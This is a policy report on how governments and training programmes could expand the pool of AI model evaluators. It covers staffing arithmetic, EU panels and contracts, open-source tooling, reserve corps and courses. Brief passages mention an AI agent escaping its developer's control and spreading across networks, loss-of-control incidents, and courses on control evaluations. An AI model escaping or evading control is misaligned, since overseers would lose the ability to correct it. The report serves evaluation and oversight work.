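The yearly total is the product of four inputs, so doubling any of them doubles it. The most important input is therefore the most uncertain one, which is probably the effort per risk. Two people could run and check a set of automated tests in two weeks, or 4 person-weeks. A team of eight that spends six weeks on expert red-teaming and an uplift study would use 48. Choosing between these methods changes the number of evaluators needed by a factor of twelve, while the number of leading developers is far less uncertain.

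Allowing more time for testing does not change the total amount of work in a year, but it greatly reduces the number of staff needed at once. Extending testing from one week to four reduces the staff needed for a single release from 60 to 15. If developers everywhere adopted the 20 business days in the EU Code, far fewer evaluators would need to be recruited.

Releases would often overlap. If release dates were random, an average of about 1.7 models would be in testing at any time (30 releases × 3 weeks ÷ 52 weeks), and three or more would be in testing about a quarter of the time. A staff of 60 would be too small about a tenth of the time. On average, though, it would have spare capacity, because 60 people can work 2,700 person-weeks a year and the tests take only 1,800. Evaluators could use the remaining time to improve their methods, but someone would have to pay for that time.

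If each of the ten developers had its own team of 20, the same work would take 200 people. Sharing staff across developers is much more efficient, but evaluators can only cover for others in their own speciality. In the original example, three simultaneous releases would occupy 12 people on each kind of risk, and idle biologists could not help an overstretched cyber team.

A few hundred people is well above 60, which counts against the claim that the field is far too small. That claim depends on slower and more thorough testing, existing staff's other duties, and work the example leaves out. For instance, developers often change their models between major releases, and the Illinois audits also examine a company's practices. Kalkar and colleagues also want independent evaluations of some of the products and workplaces that use AI, which could involve thousands of organisations. The current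 pool looks adequate for quick checks of a few new models, but not for thorough testing on several risks at once.

### Would newcomers improve the evidence?

With more evaluators, a second team could repeat an important test. Suppose each team has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 30% of 30%, or 9%. But a second test may add almost nothing if the teams use the same methods and share the same blind spots.

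The newcomers' backgrounds therefore matter. A biologist or social scientist with a different approach could find problems that another machine-learning engineer would miss. Kalkar and colleagues cite a concern that many evaluators share professional networks and ideas about risk with developers' staff, and recruiting only from those networks would do little to change this.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that recruiting many more evaluators would help. It argues that writing test questions hard enough for the best models takes a rare combination of deep expertise in a subject, judgement that is difficult to put into rules, familiarity with how AI fails, and skill in designing tests. Even a highly qualified professional may lack the last two. The paper calls the few people who have all four the "evaluative 1%" and concludes that, beyond some threshold of expertise,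 additional evaluators add little to the hardest part of a benchmark.

This argument is persuasive about writing the hardest questions, but evaluations also need people to check software, read transcripts, run trials and write reports. Newcomers could do some of this work, which would give the best question-writers more time to write questions. The top group could also grow, because professionals who know a subject well but have little experience of AI can learn how models fail, and a search among 10,000 professionals should find more exceptional evaluators than a search among 1,000. The 1% is best understood as a way of describing scarcity, since the real share probably differs between professions.

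A more serious worry is that the law may create demand faster than the field can train people. Brundage and colleagues warn that requiring more audits than competent auditors can perform encourages them to cut corners. Developers could also look for the auditor who gives the most favourable opinion. The EU's exemption reduces this danger because developers do not have to accept an unqualified evaluator, while Illinois gives the market time to prepare. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited work, such as technical analysis, as part of an audit team. That seems a safer way to bring in newcomers than giving them sole responsibility for a high-stakes test.

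Some problems would remain even with excellent staff. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, cited in the *five-step roadmap*, says that current techniques often fail to predict how AI will perform in the real world. Kalkar and colleagues add that an evaluator can apply a method correctly and still draw a conclusion it cannot support. The two deepest levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose are not yet technically feasible. The deepest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. Hiring more people to run existing tests would not make such an audit possible, but hiring more to develop better methods might.

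### Is access the real bottleneck?

Many evaluators would benefit more from better access to models than from more colleagues. Brundage and colleagues suggest that limited time and resources may be the most significant barrier to rigorous testing. Developers often let evaluators only send questions to a model and read its answers, and may strictly limit the number of questions. Some faults in the connection appear only after hours of testing. A company may also update the model partway through testing, which invalidates the earlier results.

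Adding people cannot solve all of these problems. A team of 16 might finish some tests in half the time a team of eight would need, but participants in an uplift study still need time to do the task. If the study takes six weeks and the developer allows three, adding evaluators will not make it possible. A government that paid to train 100 evaluators without securing them access to models would waste much of its money.

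But access is starting to improve. The Code of Practice provides for access, where appropriate, to a model's internal workings and to a version with few or no safeguards. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, although a developer may impose security measures, such as requiring auditors to read documents on its premises. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies, with privileges similar to employees'.

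Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publication have already raised doubts about how independent the embedded evaluators will be. But even imperfect access increases the demand for people. If ten developers each took two embedded evaluators for each of five risks, they would need 100 people full time, compared with an average of 40 in the earlier example. Deeper access also takes more skill to use, because studying a model's internal workings is harder than scoring its answers. The access objection is a good reason for improving access first, but a much weaker reason not to widen the pool of evaluators.

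### Should sensitive work stay with a few experts?

Some evaluations are too dangerous to share widely. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain information that would help them directly, and a model without safeguards is risky if an evaluator's computer is insecure. Each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. On this view, governments should give the work to a small group of people with security clearances.

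Practice in other industries offers some support for public involvement. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, Stein and colleagues (2024) studied nine auditing regimes and found that public bodies, or private bodies they appoint, tend to be more involved where risks are high and information is sensitive. Stein and colleagues also warned that too much public involvement could make a regime less efficient. Thurnherr and colleagues add that the private sector can do some classified work, but that it is difficult for private organisations to develop tests on a large scale with classified material, and impossible with the most sensitive material in some areas.

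They also caution against exaggerating how much of the work needs a clearance. Much of the development of tests for biological risk does not, because evaluators can measure harmless abilities that would also be useful to an attacker, such as explaining a laboratory method or working out why an experiment failed. Evaluators without clearances can develop and run these tests, so cleared experts can concentrate on the secret material.

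As a rough illustration, if one of the five risks in the earlier example required clearances for all of its work, that work would take 360 of the 1,800 person-weeks, or eight full-time people on average. The other four risks would still need 32 people. Access can also be partial. Evaluators can work on a developer's own servers, or an audit team can let only a few of its members see the most sensitive documents.

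### Will AI do the evaluating?

AI agents can already write and run code for experiments, so governments might worry about training people for jobs that will soon disappear. Agents will probably take over much of the coding first, while people continue to decide what to measure and whether the results support a conclusion.

Those decisions need the kind of judgement that *The Benchmark Ceiling* describes as difficult to put into rules, which should make them harder to automate. But models can also learn from examples without written rules, so the decisions may not stay hard to automate for long. Their current difficulty is a poor basis for predicting how many evaluators governments will need in several years.

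If agents did even half the work in the original example, the average number of evaluators would fall from 40 to 20. Evaluators might use the time they save to run more tests, particularly because developers change their models so often. Brundage and colleagues want to automate audit procedures wherever feasible, partly to make continuous monitoring possible. People would still have to investigate odd results, and more tests would probably produce more of them.

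Evaluators also have to choose whose agents to use. The most capable ones come from the companies whose models need testing, so a developer's model could end up helping to judge that developer's next release. Using a rival's model would avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators would still need to check a sample of its judgements themselves.

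## How governments recruit and connect outside experts

Governments mainly get help from outside experts by inviting them to workshops and advisory bodies, paying them for specific work, sharing testing software that anyone can use and improve, and borrowing people for short periods. Most of these arrangements help governments find people who can already evaluate AI models, but only some also teach new people to do it.

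### Workshops and the Network of Evaluators

The EU's AI Office began with an online workshop on 13 December 2024. It aimed to exchange methods for testing general-purpose models and advance the science behind them, according to the office's *Call for evaluators*. Applicants had to submit an abstract of a paper they had already published on a subject such as hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, discrimination or disinformation. Only registered organisations and university research groups with experience of evaluating general-purpose models were eligible. The office chose among them by technical quality, relevance and fit with its mission.

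Organisations also had to be based in Europe or have a European leader, according to an evaluator from the company PRISM Eval who shared the *Call for evaluators* on the web forum LessWrong. The evaluator offered to look for ways to work with groups that could not meet this condition. Applications closed on 8 December and the AI Office planned to notify applicants three days later, so it had little time to look into groups it did not know.

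More than 70 organisations took part, according to the European Commission's notice of the follow-up workshop. This gave the new office a quick way to find out who was doing the work. But the conditions required a published evaluation, which excluded anyone still trying to enter the field.

The follow-up workshop, held in Brussels on 28 April 2025, dealt with proportionality, or how much testing is enough for a given risk. Organisations submitted recent evaluations, and the plan was for independent reviewers to compare them with draft criteria before the meeting. Participants and reviewers would then discuss the criteria in person, and the AI Office would summarise where existing evaluations met them and where they fell short. Staff of the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, later co-wrote a paper on the same subject in *Science*. According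 to the JRC's *New paper in Science* (2026), the paper's central question is how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risks without imposing an excessive burden.

The April workshop was somewhat easier to get into. Individuals could volunteer as reviewers, and the AI Office said it might invite good reviewers to Brussels, so someone with sound judgement but no evaluation of their own could have earned a place. Reviewing other people's tests is also a good way to learn how to design one.

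The Network of Evaluators consists of the people and organisations that took part in either workshop and agreed to join. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) still defined membership this way in June 2026, so evaluators who missed both workshops apparently could not join for more than a year. That call was for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators. The AI Office has since described the workshop in a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Network members had a small advantage when applying, because they only had to mention their membership and show that they worked on the topic, while other applicants had to demonstrate their experience. A separate European Commission *Call for participants* sought experts on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work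 inside the developer's company.

In practice, the network is mostly a contact list. It does not employ anyone, and membership does not give anyone the right to test a model. Its meetings may improve the work of people already in the field, since evaluators who compare methods can notice one another's mistakes, but they are unlikely to bring in many new people.

### The Scientific Panel

On 1 June 2026, the European Commission announced that it had appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). A separate Advisory Forum represents industry, academia and civil society.

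The panel advises on which models pose systemic risk and helps develop ways to test them. It can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk in the EU. National authorities can ask for its help too. The European Commission lists a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models, how far people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves.

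The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required candidates to have a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. One area, model evaluation, covers human uplift studies, economic analysis and assessments of fundamental rights as well as benchmarks and red-teaming. Other areas include securing a developer's computers against theft and measuring the computing power used in training. The panel's expertise is therefore much broader than that of a typical evaluation team.

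Members may not work for, or have a contract with, any company that provides an AI system or general-purpose model. They must also declare jobs, consultancies, advisory posts and research funding from the past five years, and the Commission publishes these declarations. The form covers support for a candidate's research organisation as well as for the candidate personally.

Nationality rules restricted the choice further. At least four-fifths of the members should be nationals of EU states or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country may have more than three. In the published list, 49 of the 60 members are nationals of these countries, one more than the minimum. The other 11 include two Americans and two Britons. The quotas make it easier for national authorities to find an expert who knows their country, but they also limit recruitment from the United States and Britain, where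 many of the specialised evaluators work.

The European Commission opened applications for the panel on 16 June 2025, almost a year before it appointed the members (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). Qualified applicants who were not appointed went onto a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace a member who leaves during the two-year term. Before the panel existed, the Joint Research Centre (JRC) coordinated a separate pool of experts from around the world. According to the JRC (2025), this group worked between September 2024 and June 2025 on how to decide which models count as general-purpose and which might pose systemic risks.

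The Commission pays panel members only when they write or contribute to work that the AI Office has requested, and otherwise covers their travel and sometimes their living costs. If each member gave ten days a year, the panel would supply 600 days of work, about as much as 2.7 full-time evaluators working 45 weeks each. The panel is a good source of advice but could not carry out many tests itself.

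Several panel members were already prominent in the field, including Apollo Research co-founder Marius Hobbhahn, Miles Brundage of AVERI, and Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI. Most members work in academia, however, and some may not have spent much time on frontier models before. Serving on the panel could turn a few of them into evaluators, although the Commission chose them for their existing expertise.

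The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a particular model on its behalf. The Commission calls them experts under Article 92(3) and treats their role as separate from membership of the panel or the network, though one person could hold all three roles. It can appoint people from inside or outside the panel, but they must all meet the panel's standards of expertise and independence.

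| Role | How someone gets it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Network member | Takes part in one of the two workshops and agrees to join | Exchanging methods and commenting on the AI Office's ideas |
| Panel member | Applies to the Commission, which appoints members for two years | Giving advice and warning the AI Office about systemic risks |
| Article 92(3) expert | The Commission appoints the person for an evaluation | Testing a model on the Commission's behalf |

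External evaluators under the Code of Practice have a different role from any of these. The developer chooses them, and they may never have had any contact with the AI Office.

### Paying for evaluation work

The AI Office needs more help than unpaid advisers can give. In 2025 it advertised contracts for technical help with enforcing the AI Act. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* put their total value at €9.08 million, but the notice published that July gave an estimate of €9.33 million, according to the procurement site licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

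The AI Office divided the work into six lots, so that organisations could bid for the parts they knew best. Five lots each cover one kind of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI

The sixth lot pays for software and cloud computing to test AI agents. The LessWrong post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* put the cyber lot at €2 million and the CBRN and loss-of-control lots at €1.8 million each, which would leave about €3.5 million for the other three lots.

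The contractors design tests as well as run them. According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, those working on a risk first hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how harm could occur and what level of risk should cause concern. They then build new tests, adapt public ones, and write a standard procedure for assessing the risk. They also brief the AI Office regularly on new models and methods, and carry out red-teaming or uplift studies on request.

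The Commission will keep the new tests private. This makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions, but it also prevents other evaluators from checking the tests or learning from them.

FAR.AI leads the consortium for CBRN risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners. The three subcontractors are GovAI for describing threats, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of the weapons, and Equistamp for building the tests. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the manipulation lot. Dividing the work among specialists makes sense because very few organisations could have covered all of it alone.

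These specialists were already in demand. SecureBio (2026) describes the EU contract as its second major government award for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave also sits on the Scientific Panel. The panel's independence rule concerns AI providers, so it does not stop a member's organisation from working for the AI Office. But the overlap means the EU has fewer separate sources of expertise than a list of its networks, panels and contractors would suggest.

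Other contractors come from outside this small circle. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) reports that the AI Office selected the policy consultancy to work on sociotechnical risks in a project that runs until the end of 2028. The project's partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that, for cyber risks, the AI Office chose the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone together with LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory.

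These contracts are probably more likely to add skilled people. Capgemini and LNE have staff experienced in computer security and measurement who can learn to apply their skills to AI models, and a contract gives them a reason to do so. An organisation that already specialises in frontier AI may simply move its staff from one client to another. The AI Office could favour consortia that pair specialists with newcomers if widening the pool is one of its aims.

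The budget limits what the contractors can do. If all six contracts last three years, €9.08 million comes to about €3 million a year. Assuming one full-time expert costs €150,000 a year, including overheads, this would pay for about 20 people, or fewer after software and computing costs. The €1.8 million for CBRN risks would pay for four people, spread across six organisations. A large uplift study could easily use up much of that €1.8 million.

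There can be little competition even for small contracts. Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, lists a UK AISI contract from October 2025, worth about £63,500, for SaferAI to review the institute's risk-assessment methods. The institute did not advertise the work, citing "absence of competition for technical reasons", and received one tender. One small contract is weak evidence about the whole market, but SaferAI also belongs to the EU's CBRN consortium.

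#### The American agreement with Scale AI

The 2025 agreement between CAISI's predecessor and Scale AI divided the work differently. The US institute would develop tests with Scale's Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab (SEAL), and Scale would run them. Scale listed mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects, so testing did not have to start with dangerous abilities. Developers could share their results with institutes in several countries.

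Besides saving money, the agreement let the government influence what the tests measured. SEAL also had relevant experience, having created Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult exam, with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. But the arrangement relied on Scale's existing staff, so it would widen the pool of experts only if Scale hired and trained more people to meet the demand. It also depended on developers volunteering. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale, and its rivals may now be reluctant to let Scale test their models before release.

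#### Grants and bounties in Britain

UK AISI has used grants to attract researchers who would not bid for a government contract. Its Systemic Safety Grants, launched in October 2024, offered up to £200,000 per project from an initial £4 million. A £5 million Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with the same limit per project. Together, the two funds could support at least 45 projects. Much of this work covers topics other than model evaluation, such as the effects of AI on society and ways of making models safer.

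Grants take longer than contracts to produce a usable test, and they give the government less control over the result. But they are better for training, because a university can use a grant to hire a doctoral student or junior researcher, who may still be working on AI evaluation long after the project ends.

In November 2024 the institute also offered bounties for new tests of dangerous abilities. It paid separately for better agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. Applicants first submitted a design, and the institute's staff chose which designs went on to the building stage.

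A bounty is a good way to discover talent because it is open to people without a relevant job or publications. The institute can judge the test itself instead of the applicant's CV. But applicants must already be able to build a useful test, and must find the time to do it without being sure of payment. Experienced engineers with savings or flexible jobs can accept that risk more easily than students. Feedback on unsuccessful designs would make bounties more useful for training, although it would take up the time of the institute's own experts.

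### Sharing tools

UK AISI's most accessible contribution is Inspect, a framework for running evaluations. AISI released it in May 2024 under an open-source licence, so anyone can use and modify the code for free. American non-profits, universities and AI companies can use the same tool as the British government, and an evaluator who learns it in one job can use it in the next.

Inspect divides an evaluation into three main parts. The dataset contains the questions and usually the correct answers. The solver determines how the model tackles each question, for example by setting the prompt or providing tools. The scorer marks the result. A small firm testing a model on 300 multiple-choice science questions could use them as the dataset, start with a solver that only asks the question, and choose a scorer that compares the model's letter with the correct one. To measure how much a calculator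 helps, the firm would later need to change only the solver.

This structure saves beginners a lot of work and prevents some common mistakes. It also makes other people's evaluations easier to read, because each one has the same parts. But Inspect cannot check whether the firm's questions measure anything useful, so a badly designed test will still run.

Inspect Evals is a public collection of more than 100 evaluations that run on this framework. UK AISI set it up with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Many of the evaluations are versions of well-known benchmarks, which researchers originally published with their own incompatible code.

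Anyone can propose an addition through GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. The process is roughly as follows:

1. The contributor checks that nobody else is already working on the same benchmark and that it suits the collection. The maintainers prefer benchmarks that come from a credible source, that other researchers use, and that current models have not saturated.
2. The contributor writes the evaluation, together with documentation and automatic tests of the code.
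3. The contributor runs it on at least one model and compares the score with the published result. A large difference suggests an error in the new version, or a detail that the original paper left out.
4. The contributor submits the code as a "pull request", a proposal to change the shared collection. Software checks it for routine faults, and a maintainer reads it and asks for corrections.
5. Once the maintainer is satisfied, the evaluation becomes part of the collection, and other people can run it and report problems.

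Suppose a contributor adds a benchmark on which the original paper reports a model score of 70%, but the new version gives 55%. The contributor has to read the transcripts to find out why. The model may have given correct answers in a format that the scorer does not recognise, or the original researchers may have included worked examples in their prompt. Evaluators find this kind of debugging the hardest to learn, and here the beginner has a published score to aim for and an experienced reviewer to help.

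For this reason, sharing tools is more likely to add skilled people than inviting established evaluators to a workshop. Participants don't need a security clearance, a particular nationality or a PhD. The training is narrow, though. Reproducing a benchmark teaches coding and elicitation, but it gives little practice in choosing what to measure, because the original researchers have already done that. It also teaches little about uplift studies or testing unreleased models.

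The number of people who made their first evaluation for the project and were doing evaluation work a year later would be a more informative measure of success than the number of contributors. The contributor count would be a poor measure because GitHub credits small corrections as well as complete evaluations, and some contributors already work at evaluation organisations.

Open projects also need people to run them. If each submission takes five hours to review, 200 submissions would take 1,000 hours, or about 25 weeks of full-time work. The review is valuable mainly because experienced evaluators do it, and they are in the shortest supply. Automatic checks can save some of their time by catching routine faults before a maintainer reads the code.

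### Borrowing people

A secondment lets someone work in government temporarily without giving up their usual job. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, some non-profits and other levels of government, and share their salary costs. But much of the relevant expertise is in for-profit companies. LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, points out in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) that the Act excludes them.

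Agencies can appoint people from industry as temporary experts or consultants, but these appointees may not do work that the agency's regular employees already do. CAISI employs its own evaluators, so this rule could make it hard to bring in consultants for ordinary testing. Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work but do not let the agency and the person's employer share the cost, so a specialist from industry might have to accept a much lower salary during the appointment. Even these faster routes usually take three to six months.

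A secondment can spread evaluation skills, but it does not increase the total number of evaluators while it lasts, because it only moves a person from one employer to another. A university researcher who spends a year at a government institute, for example, may learn how to test unreleased models and later teach the method to colleagues. The benefit is greatest when the person comes from an organisation that does little evaluation.

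#### Public red-teaming events

Public red-teaming events involve many more people for much less time. At the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models produce outputs they should not. Singapore organised a challenge in late 2024 with 54 participants from nine countries in person and more than 300 others online.

These events supply less labour than the figures suggest. Each session at DEF CON lasted 50 minutes. If everyone used one full session, the total was 1,870 hours, or roughly what one full-time evaluator works in a year. The advantage was that over two thousand people brought different ideas about what to try. Such events may also interest some participants in a career in evaluation, but less than an hour of practice gives them little training.

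#### A reserve for emergencies

LawAI is mainly concerned about a crisis in which the government might need outside specialists within days, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or an AI agent that escapes its developer's control and spreads across computer networks. The institute argues that keeping hundreds of specialists permanently on staff at near-industry salaries would be prohibitively expensive, and that people working in the field are more likely to have up-to-date knowledge.

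It therefore proposes a national AI reserve corps, modelled partly on military reserves. The government would choose experts from companies, universities and non-profits in advance and arrange their security clearances. They would keep their usual jobs, train together regularly and become temporary government employees in a crisis. Like military reservists, they would receive pay and legal job protection. The White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Institute of Standards and Technology could host the corps.

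Model evaluation and red-teaming is one of the eight kinds of expertise in the proposal. Evaluators would be particularly useful early in a crisis, when officials need to know whether a model could have done what someone claims it did. Other reservists would handle areas such as hardware, corrupted data, or attacks on the software built around a model.

Arranging clearances in advance would remove one of the longest delays. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. But many of these clearances are open only to US citizens, which excludes a significant share of the AI experts in the country. LawAI adds that rules on past drug use may deter or disqualify other candidates.

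Conflicts of interest are harder to resolve beforehand. Many specialists own shares or share options in an AI company, and few would sell them for a few weeks of government work. Frontier developers employ hundreds of the researchers the reserve might want, so after a serious incident at one company, officials might have to choose between that company's staff and its competitors'. The organisers could reduce the problem by recruiting heavily from universities and non-profits.

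Employers might also refuse to release reservists when the government most needs them. If a fault affects several developers' models at once, each developer will want its own specialists to stay and fix it. Legal job protection would help a reservist who wants to leave for government service, but the company would still be short a specialist. Far fewer reservists could therefore be available during an industry-wide emergency than in a quiet year.

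LawAI also recommends cheaper measures. Agencies could list the experts they already employ, or pay contractors a retainer to be available at short notice. The EU AI Office has a similar arrangement on a small scale, with contractors it can call on for red-teaming and uplift studies. A retainer is quicker to set up than a new corps, but several agencies could end up relying on the same contractor without knowing it. A shared register of these commitments would show how many different people the government could call on.

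## Courses, fellowships and degree programmes

People who cannot yet evaluate a model have little to offer a government workshop or contractor, so they have to learn elsewhere. They can contribute to open-source projects, take a short course, attend a bootcamp, join a mentored research programme or study for a doctorate. A university programme devoted to evaluation has also been available since February 2026. Most of the older routes train people for AI safety research in general, and some include very little evaluation.

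### Short courses, bootcamps and hackathons

Online courses are the easiest way to start. At BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches AI safety, participants read about the risks of advanced AI and discuss them in small groups, usually alongside a job or degree. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, lists one eight-week online course that has trained more than 7,000 people, "hundreds" of whom now work in the field. If "hundreds" means about 350, that is about one participant in twenty, a respectable result for a cheap course. A course like this can help a biologist or lawyer decide whether to go further, but reading and discussion will not teach anyone to find the faults in a test.

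Bootcamps involve much more programming. ML4Good runs residential camps of a little over a week for people new to AI safety. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) takes about a month and suits people who already program well. Its eighth round, from 25 May to 26 June 2026, began with an optional week on the basics of neural networks. Participants then spent a week each on the internal workings of language models, reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) and evaluations, and a final week on their own projects.

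In ARENA's evaluations chapter, participants define a tendency they want to measure, write test questions with a language model's help, run them in Inspect, and build a simple agent. They get some practice at most steps of an automated test within a few days. A week is too short for an uplift study or expert red-teaming, so most participants leave as engineers who know something about evaluation but would still need supervision in their first evaluation job.

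The 27 people who attended ARENA in autumn 2025 rated their enjoyment at 8.9 out of 10, and the 29 who attended in early 2026 rated theirs at 9.7. Enjoyment is a poor guide to skill, but the organisers also judge each round by the quality of its participants, the skills they gain, their connections in the field, and how quickly they move into AI safety work. After participants in the fourth round found the ending abrupt, ARENA added careers advice to the fifth round's project week, with talks by staff from Apollo Research and UK AISI.

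ARENA is free for participants. According to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of £845,790 for the programme in January 2025. If that money paid for three rounds of about 28 people, the cost was roughly £10,000 per participant.

At a hackathon, which lasts only a weekend, small teams build something and submit it to judges, who may award prizes. In March 2024 Apart Research, a non-profit that organises these events, held one with METR at which teams designed tasks for testing autonomous agents. Organisers get new ideas and can spot promising people, but a team seldom has time to check whether its test measures what it should.

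### Mentored research and doctorates

MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, ran for 12 weeks in summer 2026 in Berkeley, in London and online. Each fellow worked on a project with an experienced researcher and received a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and support from a research manager. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the programme's data, puts a cohort at about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Stipends and computing budgets alone would come to about $3.24 million for a cohort that size.

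According to Longterm Wiki, MATS accepts an estimated 5 to 10% of applicants, and applicants for summer 2026 went through a general application, coding or other work tests, and interviews.

What a fellow learns depends on the mentor. Some mentors come from METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI, and a fellow who works with one of them could spend all 12 weeks on evaluation. Others supervise projects on policy or on the internal workings of models. Close supervision teaches elicitation and debugging well, because the mentor can read the same transcripts as the fellow and point out what the fellow missed. But it takes a lot of mentors' time, and a mentor with one or two fellows teaches far fewer people than a lecturer with a class of 40.

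ERA, which runs similar fellowships on reducing risks from advanced AI, received a £1,876,458 grant from Open Philanthropy in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *ERA*. The grant covers two fellowship programmes and a conference on technical AI governance.

A doctorate usually takes at least three or four years. Students learn to design studies, deal with failed experiments and defend their results to critics, which employers value. According to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the organisation recently hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes and gave full-time jobs to some of its infrastructure contractors. Contract work is therefore another way into the field for engineers who do not want to spend years at a university. Doctorates are too slow to help with the first deadlines in the new laws. Someone who starts a three-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish well after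 the Illinois audit requirement takes effect in January 2028.

### The International Programme on AI Evaluation

The International Programme on AI Evaluation is an attempt to make evaluation an academic subject in its own right. UPV's *European AI Law* (2026) calls José Hernández-Orallo the driving force behind the programme. He is a research director at the University of Cambridge, a member of the EU's Scientific Panel and a professor at UPV, a technical university in Valencia. ValgrAI, a graduate school and research network for AI in the Valencia region, awards the diploma.

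In the launch announcement, *International Programme on AI Evaluations*, the organisers argue that the existing bootcamps, online courses and mentored research left a gap in both format and content. They accept that people can do excellent work without academic training, but argue that a maturing field should have academic courses and that a recognised qualification would help decision-makers know whom to trust. On content, they argue that people confuse the different methods of evaluation, since one person may use "evaluation" to mean a benchmark and another to mean red-teaming. They add that someone who knows only one method cannot use a second to make up for its weaknesses.

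The argument about content is the stronger of the two. A week at ARENA or a project with one mentor cannot cover the range of methods, and many mistakes in evaluation come from using a convenient method that does not suit the question. The value of the qualification depends on employers, who do not yet know how well its holders perform. METR's recent hires suggest that, for now, a doctorate or a record of useful work counts for more.

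#### What participants study

The programme has ten modules, each with teaching and a small project. After an introduction and a module on how language models work, participants study experimental methods, benchmarks and red-teaming. In a module on construct-based evaluation, they learn to start by defining the ability they want to measure. Another module covers mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. A further module covers alignment and control evaluations, which examine whether a model has the goals its developer intended and whether safeguards would still work if it did not. The last two modules cover regulation and the effects of AI on society.

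This course is much broader than a typical one in machine learning. In *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, Mason-Williams (2026), who took the course, singles out its combination of psychometrics, statistics, AI and research on how people use computers. He found it useful for judging whether a study's methods measure what they are meant to measure.

The course's breadth limits how deeply it can cover each subject. If the organisers divided the 110 hours of online and practical teaching equally, each module would get 11 hours, which is enough to introduce red-teaming but not to make anyone good at it. No module is devoted to human uplift studies, although participants may meet them elsewhere in the course. The week in Valencia includes small workshops on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

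The online phase ran from February to April 2026, with lecturers from universities, the EU AI Office, UK AISI, Apollo Research and Google DeepMind, among others. Some of the teaching was open to the public, and the organisers' newsletter, AI Evaluation Digest, advertised seminars by Tom Dietterich on estimating uncertainty and Joel Leibo on evaluating groups of interacting AI agents.

In May participants met in Valencia for the capstone week. They had already started original studies in small teams with a mentor, aiming to produce publishable work. Mason-Williams presented research from AgentGuard, a collaboration with Microsoft Research, on how models' behavioural tendencies affect their performance on reasoning tasks. Hernández-Orallo also lists AgentGuard among his projects. Joining an existing project gives a participant experienced colleagues and a realistic problem, but less practice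 in deciding what to study.

#### How long it takes

Sources seem to conflict on the programme's length. ValgrAI's *The world's first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation* gives 150 hours (90 online, 20 of practical courses and 40 in Valencia). PitchMeAI's *Want to get hired at International Programme on AI Evaluation*, a job site's copy of the call for applications, gives the same total. The launch announcement lists a commitment of about 20 hours a week for a semester, which would be about 300 hours if the semester lasted 15 weeks.

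Both figures are probably right. The 150 hours appear to cover scheduled activities, while the weekly figure also includes reading, projects and other independent work. The diploma is worth 15 ECTS credits, which European universities use to measure study. VUB's *Governance and organisational aspects of AI through the prism of law*, a course page from a university in Brussels, equates one credit with 25 to 30 hours of work, including independent study. Fifteen credits would therefore be 375 to 450 hours.

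Scheduled teaching is often less than half of a course's workload. UPC School's *Postgraduate course in AI Engineering for Developers*, from a technical university in Barcelona, has 135 teaching hours for 18 credits. Participants in the Valencia programme should expect at least 300 hours of work. During the roughly 13 weeks online, scheduled activities would take eight or nine hours a week, and independent work would take most of the remaining time.

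#### Admission, funding and what came next

More than 600 people applied for the 40 places, according to Mason-Williams, so fewer than 7% got in. The organisers wanted graduate students, early-career researchers and professionals with some expertise in AI and machine learning. Coefficient Giving paid for tuition, travel and accommodation, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American non-profit, helped with administration.

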